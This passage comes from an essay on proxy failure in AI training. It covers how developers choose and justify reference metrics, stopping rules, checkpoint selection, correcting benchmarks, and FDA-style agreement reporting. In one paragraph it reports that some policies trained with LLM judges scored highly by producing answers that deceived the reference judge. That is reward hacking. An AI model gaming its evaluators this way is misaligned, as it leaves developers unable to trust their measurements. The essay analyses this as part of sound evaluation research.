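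Commenters on Armstrong's post made two replies. The first was that the mirror reference contains the proxy, so the two unsurprisingly rise together. If the proxy is GDP and the goal is human flourishing, the mirror reference is twice GDP minus human flourishing, which no one would find independently. The second was that the mirror reference is like a target drawn after shooting. Someone who had been aiming at the mirror reference would have chosen a different proxy, and that proxy would probably have diverged from it in some other way.

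These replies suggest two useful rules. A developer should choose the reference without using the proxy, and should choose it before seeing the results. The first rule excludes mirror references and copies of the proxy. Together, the rules prevent people from rigging a verdict, but they don't make it worth following, because a developer could obey both and still choose as the reference the number of times the letter "e" appears in an answer.

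### Reasons to go by a reference

Few people want a high reference score for its own sake. Neth introduces proxies as simplified substitutes for things we care about, such as education and health, and most references are substitutes too. A developer therefore usually needs a reason to rely on a particular reference, and there are several kinds of reason.

**Endorsement by the person served.** Suppose a patient wants brief medical answers and trusts a certain panel to judge them. A developer working for the patient then has a reason to follow the panel's verdicts, whether or not there is a fact about which answers are best. There must still be a fact about what the patient endorses, and this can be unclear for the reasons Steiner gives. The patient might choose the panel in the morning but by evening prefer the long answers it rejects.

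The patient might also trust the panel only because he or she falsely believes its members are physicians. A developer can discount this endorsement by appealing to the ordinary fact that the members are AI models. But a developer who discounts it because the patient has poor judgment about medical advice is relying on a view about which advice is really better, which brings back the kind of truth that the relativized definition left out.

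If one judge is more accurate than another on exam questions with known answers, it seems sensible to trust it more on questions nobody can check. This reason for trust already depends on truth, though only on truths about the checked questions. It also depends on the judge being about as accurate on the unchecked ones, which is hard to confirm once training has produced answers unlike any in the test. If the check is agreement with human graders, the developer still needs a reason to trust the graders.

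A good record makes a reference useful as evidence but gives it no authority. McPherson imagines that Hades, in a bad mood, briefly hates exactly the things that the correct ethical theory approves of. A list of what Hades hated at that moment would match the correct standard perfectly, but his hatred is too arbitrary to give people reasons. A developer who somehow knew about the match could still use the list as a guide.

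The dolphin trainers could have inspected the whole pool before giving a reward, as Steiner suggests. An inspection gives more information than a count of the pieces, and it is a better reference because the trainers themselves would abandon the count if the two disagreed. This argument depends on facts about the pool and agreement about the aim, but not on any further truth about what the trainers ought to want.

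More information is less helpful when people disagree about the aim. In the medical experiment, the judges with the rubric had information the others lacked, but this doesn't show that they were better at judging an answer's overall quality. Information can also make a judgment worse. METR did not tell maintainers which changes came from an AI, because knowing this might have biased them. Before favoring the better-informed judge, someone has to decide which information is relevant, and that depends on what the judgment is for.

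One reason to follow a maintainer's verdict is that the maintainer has the right to decide. Of the reasons to follow a verdict, this one depends least on truths about quality, because the verdict can stand even if another reviewer would be more accurate. The project's rules may grant that right, but rules can apply to people who have no reason to follow them, such as the member in Foot's example who is about to resign from a club. A contributor who wants a change merged has a reason to go by the maintainer's verdict, while one who is happy to use a private copy may not.

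To claim that everyone ought to respect the maintainer's decision is to claim more than formal authority for it. Many philosophers would count this as a truth about what people ought to do. It differs from a truth about which code is best, but it is no easier to establish by comparing scores. On Foot's view, the claim would give reasons only to people who care about the ends that such respect serves.

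People can also take on a duty to follow someone else's reference. Foot mentions a nurse who says she has to make her rounds at a certain time, and remarks that this kind of necessity depends on accepting a role, which one can always give up. Similarly, a developer who builds a medical chatbot for a hospital has a reason to use the hospital's reference for as long as they accept the job. The hospital may be entitled to prefer short answers to exhaustive ones, but it can't decide which dose of a drug is safe. If its reference gives a high score to a dangerous dose, a developer who cares about patients has a reason to ignore the score, because the dose will harm patients whatever reference the hospital has chosen.

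## Whether practitioners need more than a reference

How much a developer needs beyond a chosen reference depends on what the developer is deciding. The hospital's developer has a reason to ignore a reference score that rewards a dangerous dose, but may still be able to use the same reference to decide when to stop training.

| Decision | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|
| When to stop training | Whether the reference score is rising or falling |
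| Which checkpoint to release | Which checkpoint the reference ranks highest |
| Which of two remedies works better | Which remedy leads to the higher reference score |
| Whether to trust the released system | How good the system is, and whether the reference score reflects this in actual use |
| When to replace the reference | How the reference does by some other standard |

### Decisions that need only a direction

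Neth proposes "chill optimization", a strategy of optimizing the best available proxy and stopping as soon as true utility starts to fall, then looking for a better proxy and repeating. This requires an overall sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but no measurement of how much. An earlier strategy from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell requires much more. Their proxy keeps changing to track the features that affect true utility most and least, so someone has to measure those effects in every state.

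In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, maximizing happiness from (3, 3) first raises the reference score from 6 to 6.58. A developer who stops there, before the score falls, is close to the best feasible score, 6.64. If the developer then finds a way to measure beauty and uses it as the proxy, the optimizer trades happiness for beauty, and the score reaches 6.64 before it falls again. Stopping at that point gives the best feasible state, although the developer never knew the size of any change. Neth warns that the strategy doesn't guarantee this in general, and that things may get worse from the first step.

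Neth also doubts that people can always tell when to stop. Utility may depend on things nobody can measure, harm may appear late, and a decline may have causes other than the optimization. With a chosen reference, a developer can see whether the score fell, but still has to decide whether a lower score means worse answers. As shown earlier, a reference score can fall while answers improve if the judge's bias grows faster than quality. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated graders, gives some reason for caution. On the harder half of disputed rubric criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56 to 85 percent, where guessing would give 50.

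A panel that grades today's answers cannot detect harm that appears months after release, for example among patients who put off seeing a doctor. Causes are easier to separate in a training run than in public policy, because a developer can keep the prompts and the judge the same. But if the judge's supplier updates it during the run, the score can drop even though the model being trained hasn't changed. Rescoring an old checkpoint would reveal this.

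A fall in the measured score can also be due to chance. Suppose the true reference score rises by 1 point between two checkpoints, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points. The measured score will then fall about 36 percent of the time, so a developer who stops at the first fall will often stop too early. Using the same prompts for both measurements usually reduces the noise. Waiting for several low scores in a row also helps, but it requires more training.

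The proxy score can't replace the reference here. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at the end of training or within one evaluation interval of it. With the weak judge, the panel's score had peaked well before that.

Choosing a checkpoint requires only a ranking, but the winning checkpoint's measured score tends to be too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good by the reference and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. The choice does no harm because the checkpoints are equally good, but the developer would publish an inflated score. Wahi recommends a final, untouched evaluation set once the monitoring set has become part of the development loop.

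Two references can agree on which remedy is better while disagreeing about whether training helped at all. In the strong-judge medical run, HealthBench scores improved, but judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Both references still favored the strong training judge over the weak one. The final HealthBench score was higher with the strong judge, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the overall rating given without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, that rating fell by 0.31 points with the strong judge and 1.65 with the weak one. A developer could therefore choose the strong judge without deciding which reference to trust, and would need the size of the difference only to decide whether the strong judge is worth its higher price.

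### Whether to trust the released system

The best checkpoint may still be a bad system. Suppose a hospital will use a model to draft replies to patients only if at least 45 percent of the drafts are good enough to send unedited. The real figure is 30 percent, but a judge with the error rates in the earlier example would pass 48 percent. The hospital would then approve a system that falls well short of its requirement, even though the same judge would rank two systems correctly if its error rates were the same for both.

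Trust also depends on answers nobody has graded and on harms the rubric leaves out. For instance, a developer needs to know whether the doses in the model's answers are safe. Whether a dose is safe is a medical question rather than one about ultimate value, so a developer can need more than a reference score without needing a true objective. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

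### Why a reference might still be enough

A skeptic about true objectives can reply that even facts about doses reach the developer through some evaluator, such as a clinical trial or a pharmacist. The same is true of every measurement anyone acts on. The skeptic might work with a colleague who believes that some answers are truly best and that their panel approximates this truth. Both would see the same downturn and go back to the same checkpoint. If the colleague says the panel is wrong about some answer, the skeptic can ask for evidence, which will come from another evaluator that the skeptic can also consult. So adding the word "true" seems to change no decision.

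Neth's proposal fits this argument even though it refers to true utility. Developers would stop when they have an "overall sense" that true utility is falling, but that sense is somebody's judgment and therefore another reference.

The skeptic is right that truth doesn't supply an extra score, but beliefs about truth can still affect decisions by changing what evidence people look for. Someone who thinks the panel could be wrong has a reason to pay physicians to check answers on which the panel and the training judge agree. That reason disappears for someone who thinks a good answer is simply one the panel likes. The skeptic may still want the physicians' opinion, but would then have to explain what it could reveal about the panel.

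### How to correct a reference

Suppose a developer uses reference A in the three-checkpoint example and rejects checkpoint 3, then switches to reference B, which ranks checkpoint 3 highest. The developer may want to say that A was mistaken, but can't if failure means only divergence from a chosen reference, because it is then true both that checkpoint 3 failed by A and that it did not fail by B. The switch to B therefore corrects nothing, and it is the same kind of change as switching from A to a copy of the proxy.

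Developers do describe such changes as corrections. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. People normally retract a recommendation because they think it was a mistake.

Neth discusses a similar case, in which skeptics reject a test of intelligence after an AI system passes it, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks the skeptics' response is often reasonable, because they are updating an imperfect proxy. This defense assumes that the test was a proxy for something. If the tests weren't all meant to measure the same thing, nobody could tell whether a new test was better than the old one or just an excuse to reject the result.

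One reply is that practitioners can compare A and B using a further reference, C, as they often do. OpenAI had engineers review a benchmark's tests, and Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts. People can then find fault with a reference without claiming direct access to the truth. But this doesn't justify treating C as final. Even the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68 percent of the changes that their own projects had once merged. If someone challenges C, the developer needs another reference, and so on. In practice, the process ends when everyone involved accepts a verdict, for example that a test shouldn't reject a working program over a function's name. They might still all be making the same mistake.

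Another reply is to judge a reference by standards its users already hold, as Steiner does with people's meta-preferences. For example, if a hospital always wanted brief answers, it can say that a rubric rewarding long ones is mistaken, even if nobody noticed the conflict at first.

This reply works less well when the standards change. Suppose the hospital never cared whether patients with poor eyesight could read the answers, but later comes to care and calls its earlier indifference wrong. That indifference may not have been wrong by any standard the hospital held at the time. Steiner could answer that people also have preferences about how to revise their standards. But two hospitals with different starting points could follow their own preferences perfectly while their standards moved further apart, and the reply doesn't explain how either could be mistaken.

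A developer can also treat truth as an aim that guides revision, even though nobody can measure it directly. A and B are then two attempts to assess how good the answers really are, and either can be wrong. This explains why people retract recommendations and look for errors that none of their current references reveal. But evidence that B is better than A still has to come from other evaluators or from argument.

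Treating truth as an aim also assumes that there is a truth to find. This is plausible when the question is whether a program works or a dose is safe, but less plausible when it is whether an answer should be brief or exhaustive. Steiner challenges people who look for True Values to say how their favored procedure models humans, why that way of modeling them is good, and how it compares with reasonable alternatives. A developer who appeals to the true quality of an answer should be able to answer similar questions.

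The replies can be combined. A developer can appeal to facts when replacing a faulty test and to users' standards when replacing a rubric for style. In both cases the developer needs something beyond the old reference but doesn't need to measure the true objective.

### When the reference becomes a target

Developers can also make a reference less reliable by using it. Whenever they use its scores to stop a run, choose a checkpoint or adjust a remedy, they favor policies that score well on it, including policies that benefit from its mistakes. The effect can be much stronger when the training judge learns from the reference. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that some policies trained with such judges scored very highly with the reference judge by producing answers that deceived it.

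The proxy had not failed relative to that reference judge, because both scores rose. The researchers found the problem by reading the answers, so they were using another reference. Agreement between the proxy and the reference is therefore weak evidence of success if the reference has influenced training.

New test questions won't solve this problem if the same judge grades them. Wahi explains that new questions can reveal that a system has memorized particular cases, but they can miss a shortcut that works on the judge whatever the question. A different judge can reveal that shortcut, unless it has the same weakness. Wahi therefore recommends stating which kind of independence an evaluation provides.

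### How medicine reports agreement

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar difficulty when companies evaluate new diagnostic tests. Ideally, a company compares its test with a *reference standard*, which the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. Opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which method qualifies. If no method qualifies, the company may have to compare its test with another fallible test.

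A company that has a reference standard can report a new test's sensitivity and specificity, measured on patients with and without the condition. If there is no reference standard, FDA recommends doing the same arithmetic but calling the results *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement*.

| | Comparison test positive | Comparison test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 40 | 5 | 45 |
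| New test negative | 4 | 171 | 175 |
| Total | 44 | 176 | 220 |

Positive percent agreement is 40/44 (90.9 percent), and negative percent agreement is 171/176 (97.2 percent). If the new test were the standard, positive percent agreement would be 40/45 (88.9 percent), so a company has to state which test it uses as the standard.

FDA also gives the patients' actual conditions in this example. The tests agree on 211 patients but are both wrong about seven of them. The new test detects 44 of the 51 patients who have the condition, so its sensitivity is 86.3 percent, and a company that reported 90.9 percent as the sensitivity would overstate it. No one could tell this from the table alone. Poor agreement would be just as ambiguous, because the new test could be worse or better than the comparison test. A developer whose proxy diverges from a fallible reference faces the same ambiguity.

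FDA warns against resolving the ambiguity by rechecking only the disagreements. In the example, the tests disagree on nine patients, and a reference standard shows that the new test was right about eight of them. Some investigators would then correct the comparison test's results for those eight, which raises overall agreement from 95.9 to 99.5 percent. The seven shared errors go undetected because nobody rechecked the patients on whom the tests agreed. This procedure can never lower agreement, however bad the recheck is. Even flipping a coin for each of the nine patients would raise agreement to about 98 percent on average. To estimate accuracy, a company also has to recheck some of the cases where the tests agree. A random sample of 50 of these would have an 85 percent chance of including at least one shared error.

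OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has a similar limitation. It covered only tasks that a model did not solve consistently, so it was suited to finding tests that reject good code, but not tests that accept bad code. The audit of the tests therefore can't show whether faulty tests made scores too low or too high overall. OpenAI didn't use the results to revise anyone's score, so it didn't make the error that FDA describes. It also searched for memorized solutions across the whole benchmark.

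FDA's terms would also suit studies of AI judges. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the weak judge had 10.3 percent "false positives" and 6.8 percent "false negatives" on medical criteria, although they measured these against a panel that they don't regard as ground truth. Both figures are shares of all the criteria, so readers can't tell from them how often the judge agrees when the panel accepts a criterion. Positive and negative percent agreement would be 77 and 85 percent if the panel accepted 300 of every 1,000 criteria, but 89 and 74 percent if it accepted 600. Readers could calculate the actual rates from a complete two-by-two table.

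Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. When the FDA quadruples the number of patients without the condition and keeps both tests' error rates the same, positive percent agreement falls from 90.9 to 76.8 percent. Training changes the mix of good and bad answers, so agreement between two judges can change during a run even if both judges' error rates stay the same.

### A reporting rule for proxy failure

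The FDA asks companies to describe the method they compared their test with, explain why they chose it, and discuss its strengths and limitations. Researchers who report proxy failure could similarly name the reference, including its instructions, and disclose whether it influenced training, stopping or the choice of checkpoint. They would state where the comparison starts, report both scores, and say whether they found a gap, a growing gap or a downturn. They would also explain why they chose the reference, for example because there is evidence that it is accurate or because the person behind it has the right to decide.

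Mahmoud and colleagues describe the HealthBench result of their weak-judge medical run as evidence of "a loss in policy quality". Under this rule, they would report that the HealthBench score, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, rose from the base model's level to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, still above the base model. The training judge's score on the study's own test prompts kept rising. They could justify choosing HealthBench because physicians wrote its rubrics and it played no part in training. Readers who prefer another reference could then see which parts of the result they accept.

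Recording the reason for choosing a reference also makes it easier to say what was wrong when someone replaces it. A correctly reported score is still accurate for that reference, but the reason for relying on the reference may turn out to be false or incomplete. In February, OpenAI favored SWE-Bench Pro because models seemed less likely to have seen its solutions during training. The July audit did not refute this, but OpenAI found that many of the tasks were broken and had to correct the recommendation's other assumption, that the tasks were sound.
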